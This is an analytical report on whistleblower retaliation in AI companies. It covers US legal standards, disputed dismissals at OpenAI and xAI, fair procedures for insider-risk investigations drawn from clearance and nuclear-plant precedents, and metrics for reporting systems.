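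Under this rule, an approved employee can talk to Apollo without wondering whether the contact itself is an offence, a certainty Korbak seems to have lacked. For everyone else, the company learns of the conversation before it properly begins, which is likely to deter anyone who wanted to talk about the company.

### Common ground, and one large difference

Safety staff often need to talk to outsiders because many of the people who understand their problems work elsewhere. Aschenbrenner wanted comments from other researchers, Korbak had to answer METR's questions, and Balesni could not arrange an agreement between companies without talking to the others. People in these jobs can therefore set off an insider-risk alert just by doing their work, though the reason reported by Wang does not fit this pattern.

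Aschenbrenner and the 2026 researchers also appeal to custom in their defence. He called his sharing "totally normal at OpenAI at the time", and they say they acted within "the working norms of the time". Custom is a decent defence against an accusation of bad faith, but it doesn't show that they had permission. A company may tolerate a loose practice for years and then have good reason to end it, particularly after a breach like the one at Hugging Face, but it should tell staff about the change before it starts dismissing people.

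Aschenbrenner and Balesni each say they removed the sensitive parts of what they shared. An employee who does this has to guess what the company considers sensitive, and learns of a wrong guess only after sharing the document. Both sides are then left arguing about a judgement that nobody recorded. The public knows the reasons for both dismissals mostly from the employees' recollections of what they were told, so even what they were accused of is in dispute.

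A dismissal for lost trust is hard to contest, because an employee can show that a document was harmless but can't easily prove that his managers ought to trust him. According to ABC News, OpenAI said of the 2026 dismissals that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". The lawyer's questions to Aschenbrenner were partly about loyalty. A company that guards model weights needs to trust the people who can reach them, but the phrase "breach of trust" can cover both being careless with secrets and embarrassing the management in front of the board.

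The episodes differ most in how directly they connect a concern to a dismissal. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI named his memo to the board, an internal report of a danger, as a major reason for firing him. The three researchers dismissed in 2026 say OpenAI cited an email account and contact with outsiders. None of them says it cited a concern they had raised, and they infer that connection themselves. If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, he has the stronger complaint of retaliation, but it depends on his recollection alone. The three researchers' accounts support one another, but they wrote their letter together, and it answers charges that OpenAI has never fully set out.

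## Telling retaliation from a justified dismissal

Both sides in a retaliation case usually agree that the employee raised a concern and that the company later dismissed her. They disagree about whether raising the concern helped cause the dismissal. American courts work through that question in a fixed order, and a director or journalist who has to judge a dismissal without a trial can use the same order.

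Suppose the company dismisses the researcher five weeks after she told Compliance about the missing test result. She had copied the test log to a private account, and the company says it dismissed her for that.

### What each side has to prove

An employee alleging retaliation first has to show that she did something legally protected, such as reporting a suspected breach of law under California's section 1102.5. The California Legislature's *Protected employee conduct* (2023), which last amended that section, keeps a clause protecting disclosures "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties". This clause matters a great deal to safety staff because, without it, a company could argue that a tester who reports a bad result is only doing her job.

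Tech Policy Press published a criticism that SB 53 departs from standard whistleblower law by demanding more than a good-faith concern. The criticism is fair about the catastrophic-risk threshold, but the statute's requirement of reasonable cause is ordinary, and section 1102.5 also requires it.

Next, she has to show that the people who dismissed her knew about the report. Under section 1102.5, it is enough that the company believed she had disclosed something or might do so. A company that fires the wrong person over a tip to the Attorney General has therefore still retaliated. She must then show some harm, which is easy after a dismissal and harder if she was only treated coldly at work for a month.

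Finally, she has to prove the causal link, and courts have disagreed about how. Wallen Lawson sold paint for a manufacturer, PPG, through a chain of hardware stores. He said his supervisor had told him to mix slow-selling paint to the wrong shade, so that the stores would have to sell it cheaply and PPG would not have to buy it back. He complained twice to the ethics hotline. PPG eventually told the supervisor to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson's reviews. Some months later the supervisor and his own boss recommended firing Lawson, who had often missed his sales targets.

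In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.*, a federal judge threw out Lawson's retaliation claim because he could not show that the company's complaint about his performance was a pretext, a false reason covering the real one. Kruger (2022) wrote for a unanimous California Supreme Court that this was the wrong test. An employee only has to show that retaliation was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard than "more likely than not", that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons.

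The older test assumes that a company has one true reason for dismissing someone, but real decisions often mix lawful and unlawful motives. The researcher would probably lose under the older test, because she did copy the log and the company did object to that. Under the newer test, she can win even if the objection was sincere, as long as her complaint also contributed to the dismissal. The company would then have to prove that it would have dismissed her over the log even if she had never complained, not just that it could have. Its best evidence would be an earlier case in which it dismissed an engineer who had raised no concerns for doing the same thing.

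The case is harder if the company found the copied log only because her complaint led it to look. A court might doubt that the copying is a reason for dismissal independent of the complaint. But if courts ignored everything a company found that way, an employee could steal files and then avoid dismissal for the theft by complaining.

### How the laws differ

The text of SB 53 on FindLaw sets the same two burdens in almost the same words. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as drafted, would take its burdens of proof from a federal law for aviation workers, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does for people who report shareholder fraud. That law also requires the employee to show a contributing factor and the company to present clear and convincing evidence. According to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Favor of Whistleblower Plaintiff* (2024), about a dozen other federal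 whistleblower statutes use the contributing-factor standard. The choice of law therefore makes little difference to an employee on this point.

SB 53 and the federal AI bill may differ on whether an employee must prove that the employer meant to retaliate. Kruger accepted that a California employee must. Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024) that a Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower does not have to. As Employment Law Worldview explains, it made no difference whether the bank fired Trevor Murray for complaining or because it thought he would be happier in a job without regulatory duties. The federal AI bill would probably follow *Murray*. A manager who removes the researcher from testing because the dispute is making her miserable could then be liable even without ill will, but it is unsettled whether he would be liable under SB 53.

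Retaliation can still be hard to prove after *Murray*. In 2025 a federal appeals court threw out Murray's jury verdict because the judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. The court required proof that his complaint had actually helped cause the dismissal.

The exception for trade secrets may matter more to AI staff. Section 1102.5 does not apply to a company's actions against employees who violate the confidentiality of "trade secret information". The company could argue that the section does not protect the researcher because of the copied log. SB 53's whistleblower section has no such exception, so she should rely on both sections.

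### Dismissed within six weeks

Employees who allege retaliation often point first to the timing of their dismissal. Suppose a company has 400 open critics and dismisses 3 per cent of its staff each year for reasons unrelated to criticism. In any six weeks, it would dismiss about 1.4 of the critics on average (400 × 0.03 × 6/52), and the chance of it dismissing at least one would be about 75 per cent. If all 400 had raised a concern just before the six weeks began, anyone dismissed could truthfully say that she lost her job within six weeks of complaining. Journalists would hear from her but not from the 398 or so critics who kept their jobs.

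Whether the timing makes retaliation more likely than not depends on how often the company retaliates, which outsiders don't know. If it also dismissed one critic as punishment in those six weeks, about 42 per cent of the critics it dismissed would be victims of retaliation. If it dismissed four as punishment, the share would be about 74 per cent.

Figures for the whole company would make the evidence stronger. Barring a mass layoff, six or more of the 400 would lose their jobs within six weeks of complaining by coincidence only about 0.3 per cent of the time. A comparison with people in the same jobs who had not complained would be better still. An employee rarely has these figures, but her lawyer can ask a court to make the company produce them.

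In an individual case, the order of events matters more than the number of weeks between them. The relevant gap runs from when the manager learned of the complaint to when the company first moved towards dismissal. If he drafted the dismissal before he heard about the complaint, firing the employee the day after he heard doesn't show retaliation. If he praised her on Monday, learned of the complaint on Tuesday and opened an inquiry into her on Wednesday, the timing is strong evidence of it. A long gap doesn't rule out retaliation, because a manager can wait for the next round of layoffs.

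California gives timing more weight than this arithmetic supports. Under section 98.6 of its Labor Code, a court presumes retaliation if the company acts against an employee within 90 days of a protected report, unless the company rebuts the presumption. The presumption covers reports that section 1102.5 protects, but probably not those that only SB 53 protects, because legislators put SB 53's clause in a different chapter. In the example, about three of the 400 critics would lose their jobs within 90 days by coincidence. The presumption is still sensible, because the company has the records that could rebut it.

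### Other evidence and how it misleads

The company's treatment of other people who broke the same rule is usually more informative. If thirty engineers copied files to private accounts and only the researcher lost her job, the company needs to explain why it treated her differently. The difference may be justified if her log recorded a working cyberattack and their files were slide templates.

A company can also dismiss everyone it catches copying files and still catch mostly critics, if its insider-risk software flags critics more often. A court that compared only the punishments would miss this disparity. The researcher's lawyer should therefore ask whose records the company searched, as well as whom it dismissed.

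Changing its explanation for a dismissal makes a company look dishonest, but it doesn't prove retaliation. A manager who cites poor performance on Monday and a leak on Thursday may be looking for a reason that will hold up, or he may have learned about the leak on Wednesday. Two managers can also have had different reasons for the same decision. A consistent explanation doesn't prove that the dismissal was justified, because a lawyer may have written it on the first day. If the company finds out after dismissing an employee that she had taken files, it cannot use that as its reason for dismissing her, but a court may award her less.

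A written rule best supports a company's case for a dismissal when it is specific, predates the complaint and is generally obeyed. If half the staff break a rule every day, a manager can use it as a pretext to dismiss any of them. The lack of a rule proves less than employees tend to think, because some acts, such as planting a listening device in the boardroom, are clearly misconduct even without a written ban.

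Who started the inquiry also matters. An automatic alert looks better for the company than a request from the executive she criticised, but the software may have counted her complaint as a sign of risk. A neutral investigator may be relying on that executive's account. In a 2011 case about an army reservist, the US Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when a biased supervisor's reports lead someone else to dismiss an employee. However, the person she criticised is often her manager, who would also be the first to notice real misconduct on her part.

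### The OpenAI executive who opposed "adult mode"

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive and its vice-president of product policy, in January 2026. The company cited sex discrimination and denied that her objections to launching ChatGPT's "adult mode" had played any part. Sam Altman had announced the mode, which would allow sexual content, in October 2025. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* reports that the dismissal followed a leave of absence, and TechSpot reports that a male colleague made the accusation. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* reports that she called the accusation "absolutely false" in a statement to the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story.

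A retaliation claim might fail at the first step. California law does not protect an employee for opposing a lawful product because she thinks it is a bad idea. She would need to have told someone in authority that the launch would break a law, for example because the safeguards would let children in. If she did, OpenAI's knowledge and the harm would be easy to prove.

OpenAI could not ignore the colleague's accusation. The law also protects people who complain of sex discrimination, and dropping his complaint because she was a known critic would have been unfair to him. The date of the accusation would therefore be more useful evidence than the date of the dismissal. The company's account becomes much more believable if he complained before she opposed adult mode, and less so if he complained afterwards and was working on the launch. The investigator's findings and OpenAI's treatment of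 other executives who faced similar accusations would also matter.

None of this is public, and Beiermeister does not appear to have sued, so OpenAI has not had to prove anything. The public evidence doesn't establish either that OpenAI retaliated against her or that she discriminated against anyone.

### Devin Kim's case against xAI

Devin Kim worked at xAI, the company founded by Elon Musk that makes the chatbot Grok and now belongs to SpaceX. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which Kim's lawyers filed in a California court on 9 June, gives only his side.

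Kim joined in April 2024, and xAI promoted him that December. From then on, he says, he complained to his supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, and to others that the company spent too little on safety. He warned that Grok might help people make bombs or biological weapons. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and Kim moved to the safety team full-time. In August he sent the legal department a written report on racial discrimination by Grok, and Ba received a copy.

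On Friday 12 September Kim briefed Musk on this work. By Kim's account, Musk told him that Ba had been unable to name a single rubric xAI used to evaluate its models. Kim planned to hold a demonstration for the company's leaders the following week. On Monday evening Ba told him that the safety project was "not working out" and dismissed him.

Kim says Ba made several accusations in that meeting and then withdrew them. He also says Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, argued with Ba that night and told Kim afterwards that Ba kept changing his reason.

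If this is accurate, Kim has much stronger evidence of a causal link than Beiermeister has. Ba knew about the concerns and made the decision himself, one working day after Kim had spoken to Musk. If the law protects the August report, it also falls within California's 90-day presumption. xAI could answer that it had not dismissed Kim during nine months of complaints. Kim could reply that by September he had reached Ba's boss.

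The weak point is again whether the law protected the complaint. SB 53 was not yet in force, so Kim must have had reasonable cause to believe that he was reporting a breach of some other law. A complaint about too few staff or too little money doesn't allege a breach. His lawyers cite a federal law on explosives and a state policy that nobody "should be discriminated against" in the use of AI, though the policy reads more like a principle than a command. Their consumer law argument is stronger, because Kim says he believed xAI was misrepresenting Grok to customers as safe and unbiased, but a court will want to know whether he said so at the time.

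Ba may have had several motives. He may have resented looking ignorant in front of Musk, but if Kim's safety work caused the embarrassment, the work still contributed to the dismissal. Kim also alleges that xAI wanted to stop his shares from vesting. That motive would not help the company's defence, since avoiding payment is hardly a legitimate reason to dismiss someone.

Hendrycks would be an important witness, and xAI's lawyers will surely point out that he co-founded the Center for AI Safety. That nonprofit had named Kim its president the week before he sued, according to *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. Hendrycks's account could still be true, but a message he wrote on the night of the dismissal would be better evidence than his memory of it. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters,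 and neither an answer from them in court nor a ruling appears to be public.

### Why the public rarely learns the answer

Companies usually cite privacy when they decline to explain a dismissal. In Beiermeister's case that is a serious reason, because the colleague who accused her did not choose to be in the news. A company that publicly describes an employee's misconduct also risks a defamation suit. But a dismissed employee can waive her own privacy. If she agrees in writing that the company may publish its reasons and it still refuses, it needs another justification, such as protecting a witness or a trade secret.

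Many disputes never reach open court. American employment contracts often require arbitration, a private hearing before a decision-maker whom the two sides pay. The decision usually stays confidential and sets no precedent. If Kim's contract requires arbitration, xAI could ask the judge to send his case there.

Other disputes end in settlements, in which the company pays without admitting fault and both sides typically agree not to disclose the amount. Companies have most reason to settle the cases they expect to lose, so public rulings may make employees' claims look weaker than they are. But companies also pay to end weak claims when a trial would cost more or come at a bad moment. Kim sued three days before SpaceX's planned stock market flotation, so a settlement would be weak evidence of who was right.

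### A complaint as a shield

Employers worry that the law rewards people who complain because they expect to lose their jobs. An engineer who receives a final warning can report a safety concern the next day. If the company later dismisses him for something unrelated to the report, it may have to rebut a presumption of retaliation.

PPG raised a version of this worry, arguing that the contributing-factor test would send too many "meritless claims" to trial. Kruger answered that a company can still win before trial by showing that it would have made the same decision anyway, and that complaints about the standard belonged with the legislature. Monday's warning would help the company a good deal because it predates the report. The engineer would also need reasonable cause for the concern.

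The burden of proof is still heavy for a company that keeps poor records. A manager who has put up with bad work for a year without writing anything down may have an excellent reason to dismiss someone but no clear and convincing proof of it. Some managers will respond by not disciplining anyone who has complained, which is unfair to the colleagues who have to do that person's work.

SB 53's temporary orders make it more important to tell retaliation from a justified dismissal, because a judge can grant one on a showing of reasonable cause, and an appeal does not suspend it. The judge must also consider whether the dismissal would frighten other staff into silence. The statute still lets a company discipline or dismiss an employee for conduct "unrelated to the claim of the retaliation". It also leaves the form of the order to the judge, who could restore the pay of an employee suspected of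 theft without restoring access to the company's model weights. Cases like the researcher's are difficult because she copied the log to support the complaint, and the two sides will disagree about whether the copying was unrelated.

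## Keeping security investigations from punishing dissent

In another hypothetical case, a frontier developer invites an outside group to evaluate its next model, and a safety researcher named Owen answers the group's questions. In February he tells Compliance that the company is cutting its own tests short. In March the evaluators ask him for the settings of one test. He sends them a forty-page file after deleting the parts he considers sensitive, but he misses a line on page 31 that describes an unreleased training method. Three hours later the company's data-loss prevention software finds the line.

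Under a poor procedure, the analyst who gets the alert opens Owen's record and sees his complaint, because Compliance and HR feed their files into the same system. She asks the executive in charge of the launch whether anyone authorised sending the file. The executive, whose testing schedule Owen had criticised, says no. On the third day managers call Owen into a meeting, tell him the company no longer trusts him and take his badge. Nobody gives him the accusation in writing, and he can no longer open the message in which his manager told him to send the file. Nobody asks the evaluators to delete the line until the fifth day. By then two of Owen's colleagues have stopped answering the evaluators' emails.

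Everyone at the company may have acted honestly. The executive hadn't authorised the file, and the analyst saw a leak by someone with a grievance. But the company now can't show that it would have dismissed a researcher who had never complained, and it left its secret with outsiders for five days.

A better procedure has seven parts. The company should use it for anyone it accuses of a leak, whether or not that person has complained.

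### Before anyone is under suspicion

The company should first write down what staff may share with each outside evaluator. For example, the rules might let staff send test settings and results freely, require a second person to check raw logs before they are sent, and prohibit sending model weights or unreleased training methods. The rules should name someone who will answer questions about unclear cases within a working day. They should also state what happens to an employee who promptly reports their own mistake, because the company needs to hear about a mistaken disclosure quickly if it wants to recover the secret.

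Written rules prevent the kind of argument that followed the dismissals at OpenAI, where the company cited clear policies and the researchers cited the working norms of the time. Writing the rules takes lawyers and engineers several days, and they need updating with every project. If a sudden incident forces a company to start sharing information before the rules are finished, it can issue a one-page interim version and date every change, so that nobody judges an email sent in March by a rule written in April.

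Next, the company should keep the staff and records for employee concerns separate from those for insider risk. An analyst who has never seen Owen's complaint can't hold it against him. INSA, the security association, recommends nearly the opposite: IT, HR and Compliance should coordinate detection, scoring and response. A company can reconcile the two if Compliance helps write the insider-risk programme's rules but doesn't hand over individual complaints. Security staff who need a complaint file, perhaps because they suspect a thief wrote the complaint as cover, should have to ask a named official who records the request and the reason.

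This separation will sometimes cause investigators to miss a real connection. A company with fifty employees may also be too small for two teams, and might have to pay an outside firm to receive concerns. The investigator will often learn of the complaint anyway, since an accused employee is likely to mention it in his defence. She should then record the date.

The company should also forbid its insider-risk programme to count dissent as a warning sign. The ban should name internal complaints, petitions, refusals of work, criticism of management, and contact with a lawyer or regulator, because otherwise a supplier's software can go on scoring complaints as "negative sentiment". Threats to damage systems or hurt people should still count as warning signs. The ban prevents investigations that begin only because someone is a critic, but the company loses some early warning of the occasional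 saboteur who complains first.

### While the facts are unclear

A company that suspects an employee of a leak should limit their access before it considers dismissing them. Owen would no longer be able to send files outside the company or open the training project. He would keep his job, pay, share vesting, contact with Compliance and read-only access to his own messages. Someone suspected of copying model weights should lose all access to company systems but stay on full pay and get the relevant records through the investigator.

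Limiting an employee's access avoids the harm of a mistaken dismissal, which is hard to undo, and of a full lockout, which would leave him unable to defend himself or pursue the concern he raised. However, the company has to keep paying someone who may be a thief, and colleagues will notice that he has lost some access. The restriction can also become a punishment if nobody is responsible for ending it, so it should lapse after 30 days unless someone outside the investigation renews it.

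The employee should then get the allegation in writing, with the date, the file, the recipient and the rule he may have broken. He should have about five working days to answer and be free to consult a lawyer. Putting the allegation in writing stops the company from changing its reason later, and letting him answer may clear up a misunderstanding that would otherwise end in a dismissal. This practice would also have helped with the rumour about a board memo at OpenAI, which Korbak and colleagues say they never had a chance to answer. The company's lawyers will dislike it, because a written allegation can become evidence in a lawsuit. They may try to make the wording vague, which would defeat the purpose.

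### The decision and the appeal

No serious penalty should take effect until someone outside the employee's management line has approved it. This reviewer could be an independent director or a lawyer who does no other work for the company's executives. Unlike the investigator, the reviewer should know about the employee's complaint. She should ask who started the inquiry, what happened to other people who broke the same rule, and whether the company would have chosen this penalty for someone who had never complained.

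This prevents the executive Owen criticised from deciding his case. The fees are modest, since if 20 cases a year reach the reviewer and each takes her two days, the company pays for 40 days of work. The bigger drawback is that managers have to wait and justify themselves to someone who may know much less about the work than they do.

Finally, the employee should be able to appeal to someone other than the first reviewer, who must answer by a fixed date and can reverse the decision. An appeal can correct the first reviewer's mistakes and take late evidence into account. It also leaves the employee's team uncertain for several more weeks, and may force managers to take back someone they no longer want.

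### American security clearances

The US government has tried for more than a decade to combine insider-threat programmes with protection for whistleblowers. In October 2011, after an army analyst gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of secret documents, President Obama ordered agencies with classified networks to look for insider threats. His order, reprinted in the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011), bars these programmes from seeking to "deter, detect, or mitigate" disclosures that whistleblower law protects.

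That is narrower than a ban on counting dissent against someone. It covers lawful disclosures, so it does little for an analyst who has only criticised her boss in a meeting. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it.

Agencies keep their records only partly separate. Minimum standards issued in 2012 require HR and security offices to give the programme personnel files, disciplinary records and polygraph reports. Agencies may give more protection to material held by an inspector general, the internal watchdog who receives whistleblowers' complaints, by requiring a senior official to request it.

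The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) recommends including whistleblower-protection officials in the group that designs a programme, having lawyers review its daily procedures, training analysts to recognise their own biases, and using only triggers that have a rational connection to insider threats. But it also lists the inspector general's office among those likely to hold relevant information about employees. An agency could follow this advice and still have one office that both takes complaints and helps the people looking for threats.

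Presidential Policy Directive 19, signed in 2012, separately forbids agencies to retaliate against whistleblowers by acting against their jobs or security clearances. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the agency's own inspector general examines the complaint first, and the employee can then ask the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community for an external review. The agency head must "carefully consider" the first inspector general's findings, according to an agreement at the Office of Personnel Management, but makes the final decision.

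In 2014 Congress passed a law protecting employees against clearance retaliation. The U.S. Code calls for procedures that let employees appeal a loss of access and, as far as practicable, keep their employment status in the meantime. But employees can't appeal a suspension for an investigation if it lasts a year or less. The agency can go beyond a year by certifying that it needs more time to prevent imminent harm to national security.

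Limiting an employee's access can be very harsh in practice. The National Security Law Firm, summarising a review by the Justice Department's inspector general, reports that suspensions lasted about 17.5 months on average before a decision on the clearance. The FBI routinely suspended people without pay during that time. The department had no formal process for contesting a suspension as retaliation, even after a year. At an AI company, a restriction that long would probably outlast several model releases, and the employee's concern would be out of date.

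### How often clearance appeals succeed

The worst figures come from a draft report by the intelligence agencies' top watchdog, which stopped work on it in 2017. Poulsen (2018) revealed in *U.S. Intelligence Shuts Down Damning Report on Whistleblower Retaliation* that the draft covered 190 alleged reprisals at six agencies, which had ruled for the whistleblower in only one case, after 742 days. According to Whistleblowers Blog's *National Security Whistleblowers*, the agencies investigated only 61 of the complaints and ruled 57 unsubstantiated.

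The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2025) and *Semiannual Report* (2026) contain more recent figures. The panels in the table are the outside reviews available once an employee has completed the agency's own process.

| Period | Type of case | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2016 | Reprisal complaints at six agencies | 190 received, 61 investigated | 1 decided for the employee |
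| October 2024 to March 2025 | Requests for a panel | 10 new, 27 under assessment | 3 closed; no panel decisions |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | Requests for a panel | 5 new, 28 under assessment | 3 closed; 1 panel waiting for members |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | Reprisal investigations finished by the Intelligence Community Inspector General | 6 | 1 partly substantiated |

If the office closed three requests every six months, it would need more than four and a half years to clear the 28 requests, even if nobody filed another. An employee has 60 days to ask for a panel, according to the Intelligence Community Inspector General's *External Review Panel Request Form*. The Inspector General can decline to convene one under the U.S. Code's *Inspector General external review panel*. A panel's 270-day deadline starts only when it convenes, and the panel can only recommend a remedy to the agency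 the employee is complaining about.

Earlier stages are slow too. *Whistleblower Protection* (2020), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, examined investigations of every kind at six intelligence watchdogs. Completed cases took between 113 and 410 days on average, depending on the office, and the 87 open cases had been running for 589 days on average. In the reprisal files GAO checked, three of the six offices did not consistently record sending complainants the required notices.

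Weak claims alone are a poor explanation for one success in 190 complaints, particularly when the agencies never investigated 129 of them. Still, the low success rate doesn't prove that agencies reject good claims. In one case that the Intelligence Community Inspector General turned down, five of the eight actions that the employee called reprisals had happened before the disclosure. Strong claims do sometimes succeed, as when the Pentagon's inspector general found in *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation* (2024) that a Navy official had recommended revoking someone's clearance in reprisal for protected disclosures.

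Courts seldom intervene in security clearance disputes. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court sharply limited judges' power to review clearance decisions. A federal appeals court relied on *Egan* in April 2026 to reject a former Homeland Security employee's claim that his clearance had stalled in retaliation for discrimination complaints, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026).

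Judges have been firmer about notice. ACLU of DC's *Cruz-Martin v. Dept. of Homeland Security* (2020) describes a 2007 ruling that an agency cannot cite the loss of a clearance as its only reason for suspending someone from work. The agency must tell the employee enough about the underlying grounds to answer them. If agencies that handle state secrets can do this, an AI company can tell Owen which line of which file it objects to.

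The clearance system's rules are fair, but its reviews are slow and its panels can't order anything. An AI company that copied the rules should add deadlines that run from the day an employee applies for review, and bind itself in advance to accept the reviewer's decision.

### Nuclear plants and Millstone

Nuclear power companies also have to vet people who might report them. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 73.56, requires American plants to conduct a psychological assessment of anyone who can enter their protected areas without an escort, and to check that person's identity, work history, credit and criminal record. Staff must then report colleagues whose conduct seems questionable, a practice called behavioural observation.

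A worker who loses access has a right to know the grounds, add information and get an impartial review by managers. The worker remains without access during the review. This is a reasonable model for an AI company's most sensitive systems, although the reviewer can be another manager at the same company.

The rule against retaliation, 10 CFR 50.7, applies to nuclear plants and their contractors, and protects workers who report concerns to their employer or to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC can fine a company that breaks the rule, or suspend or revoke its licence. Separately, the worker has 180 days to ask the Labor Department for reinstatement and lost pay. Most plants also run an employee concerns programme, which takes complaints outside the normal chain of command. The NRC encourages these programmes but doesn't generally require them.

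Psychological fitness checks at nuclear plants help protect reactors from unstable operators, but they can also discredit sane employees who raise concerns. After an engineer at the Turkey Point plant in Florida raised safety concerns, his employer ordered him to undergo a psychological examination and dismissed him when he refused. The Secretary of Labor ruled in the engineer's favor in 1996.

The Millstone plant in Connecticut had the rule against retaliation and a concerns programme, but its managers still punished critics. In 1993 the NRC fined the owner, Northeast Utilities, $100,000 over the harassment of Paul Blanch, an engineer who had raised safety problems. By then another engineer, George Galatis, had discovered that operators at one of the three reactors were moving hot fuel into a storage pool too early, sometimes starting about 65 hours after shutdown when they should have waited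 250. Galatis pressed the company for about two years before he went to the NRC, whose staff had known of the practice and tolerated it.

*Time* magazine put the story on its cover in March 1996. By the end of that month, all three reactors were out of service. That autumn, an NRC review group concluded that Millstone had for years been an unhealthy working environment that did not tolerate dissent. In October the NRC ordered the company to produce a plan for handling employees' concerns and to pay for an independent group to oversee it. The reactors could not restart until the NRC was satisfied.

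In August 1997, with the overseers already at work, the new system failed to stop managers from dismissing two contractors who had raised concerns about valves. The company later accepted that it had handled the case badly, and created a board of executives to check proposed disciplinary action before it took effect. That board is the nuclear industry's closest precedent for an outside review of Owen's case, although its members were part of management.

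One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, while the oldest never reopened. The shutdowns had many technical causes, so better treatment of critics cannot explain the whole recovery. In December 1997 the NRC also proposed a $2.1 million fine, then its largest, mostly for technical violations. But a $100,000 fine for harassment had little effect on the company, which changed when it could not run its reactors without convincing outsiders that employees could speak up.

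No regulator can currently keep an AI company's models switched off until the company treats critics better. A company's board could apply part of that pressure by delaying a launch while a reviewer considers a plausible claim that managers punished someone for questioning the launch. These delays would be expensive, and companies might reasonably limit them to cases involving concerns about severe risks.

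### Three objections

Security staff worry that written notice will warn a thief, who could delete the evidence or flee. The company can largely avoid this risk by copying the records and cutting dangerous access before it sends the allegation. It should also be able to delay notice if a named senior official certifies a specific reason, such as a request from the police. The delay should expire after ten days unless the outside reviewer renews it.

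This won't remove the whole risk. If the FBI wants to watch a suspected spy for three months, the company will have to keep quiet for that long and find ordinary-looking reasons to keep him away from the model weights. A notice can also reveal how the company detects leaks, though the company can usually describe the file and the recipient without mentioning the software that found them.

Managers worry more that employees will file complaints to avoid discipline. Under the nuclear rule, protected activity does not make someone immune from discipline for legitimate reasons. If every accused employee gets notice, a chance to answer and a review, filing a complaint gains him very little. It gives the reviewer one more question to consider, and the reviewer can deal fairly quickly with a complaint filed the day after an alert.

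The last objection is that each extra reviewer could leak the secret. Intelligence agencies address this by using people who already have clearances. For example, *New Policies and Procedures for External Review Panels*, from the Intelligence Community Inspector General, describes panels of three inspectors general. An AI company could vet two or three reviewers in advance and have them read the material on company machines, without copying it.

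Reviewers often need less information than the company thinks. To judge Owen's case, the reviewer has to know that the line describes an unreleased training method and how much a rival could learn from it. She doesn't need to understand the method, because an engineer from another team can explain the damage. An embedded assessor would have a conflict of interest as the reviewer if the file went to the assessor's own organisation, however convenient the choice might seem.

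### Owen's file under the better procedure

Under the better procedure, security calls the evaluators first, within an hour of the alert, and asks them to delete the file. The evaluators confirm the same afternoon that two people had opened it and neither had passed it on. The company copies Owen's records and blocks him from sending files outside the company. The investigator sees the file, the alert and the sharing rules, but not Owen's complaint to Compliance.

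On the second day Owen receives a one-page allegation citing the line on page 31 and the rule against sharing unreleased training methods. He replies that his manager told him to send the file, and that he had searched for the project's name and deleted every mention of it. The line used an older name for the same project. The investigator finds the manager's message and 14 deletions elsewhere in the file, which fit his explanation. She also finds that two colleagues made similar mistakes in the past year and received extra training.

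Owen's manager wants a final written warning. The outside reviewer, who knows about the February complaint, asks why Owen should get a heavier penalty than his colleagues did, and the manager has no good answer. On the twelfth day Owen gets the same training as the others, and for six months a second person has to check anything he sends outside the company. He regains his access and doesn't appeal. Meanwhile, compliance has kept investigating whether the company cut its tests short.

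If the records had instead shown that Owen sent the unedited file to a friend at a rival company, the early steps would have been the same. He would have lost access on the first day, received the allegation once the company had secured the evidence, and had a chance to explain. The reviewer would have found that the company dismisses people for this whether or not they have complained, and approved his dismissal. The company would have paid him for perhaps two weeks longer than under the poor procedure, and had a much better case if he sued.

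## Checking whether a company's system works

A company can write a good procedure for handling concerns and then fail to follow it. To check whether the company follows its procedure, a board or a regulator needs figures on what happened to past reports and to the people who made them. A board can order the company to produce these figures. Someone with a job offer can also ask for them, and although she can't force the company to answer, it has a reason to if it wants to hire her.

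### Six measures

An anonymous survey, preferably run by an outside firm, can measure whether staff know about a reporting channel and whether they are afraid to use it, since either problem can keep people from reporting. The Future of Life Institute's benchmark for AI companies is that at least 70 per cent of staff should agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear". A company can meet this benchmark even if few people on one team agree. For example, suppose a company has 5,000 staff, including 200 safety researchers. If only 30 per cent of the safety researchers agree, compared with 75 per cent of everyone else, the overall figure is still 73 per cent.

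The other five measures come from the company's own case records. The largest set of comparison figures is in NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), which covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. NAVEX sells reporting software, so it has an interest in showing that such systems are busy and useful. The table's figure for anonymous reports comes from Safecall (2026), which runs whistleblowing hotlines.

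| Measure | How to calculate it | Benchmark | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and trust | Share of staff who can name the channel and think it safe | 70% feel safe (Future of Life Institute target) | The average can hide one frightened team |
| Reports per 100 employees | Reports in a year, divided by staff, times 100 | 1.65 (NAVEX median) | Few of the reports may concern serious dangers |
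| Share anonymous | Anonymous reports divided by all reports | 56% (Safecall) | A high share can show fear of managers or trust in the software |
| Share upheld | Reports that investigators confirmed, divided by reports closed | 44% (NAVEX median) | A company can raise it by discouraging uncertain reports |
| Days to close | Median days from report to outcome | 28 (NAVEX median) | A quick answer may mean that nobody investigated |
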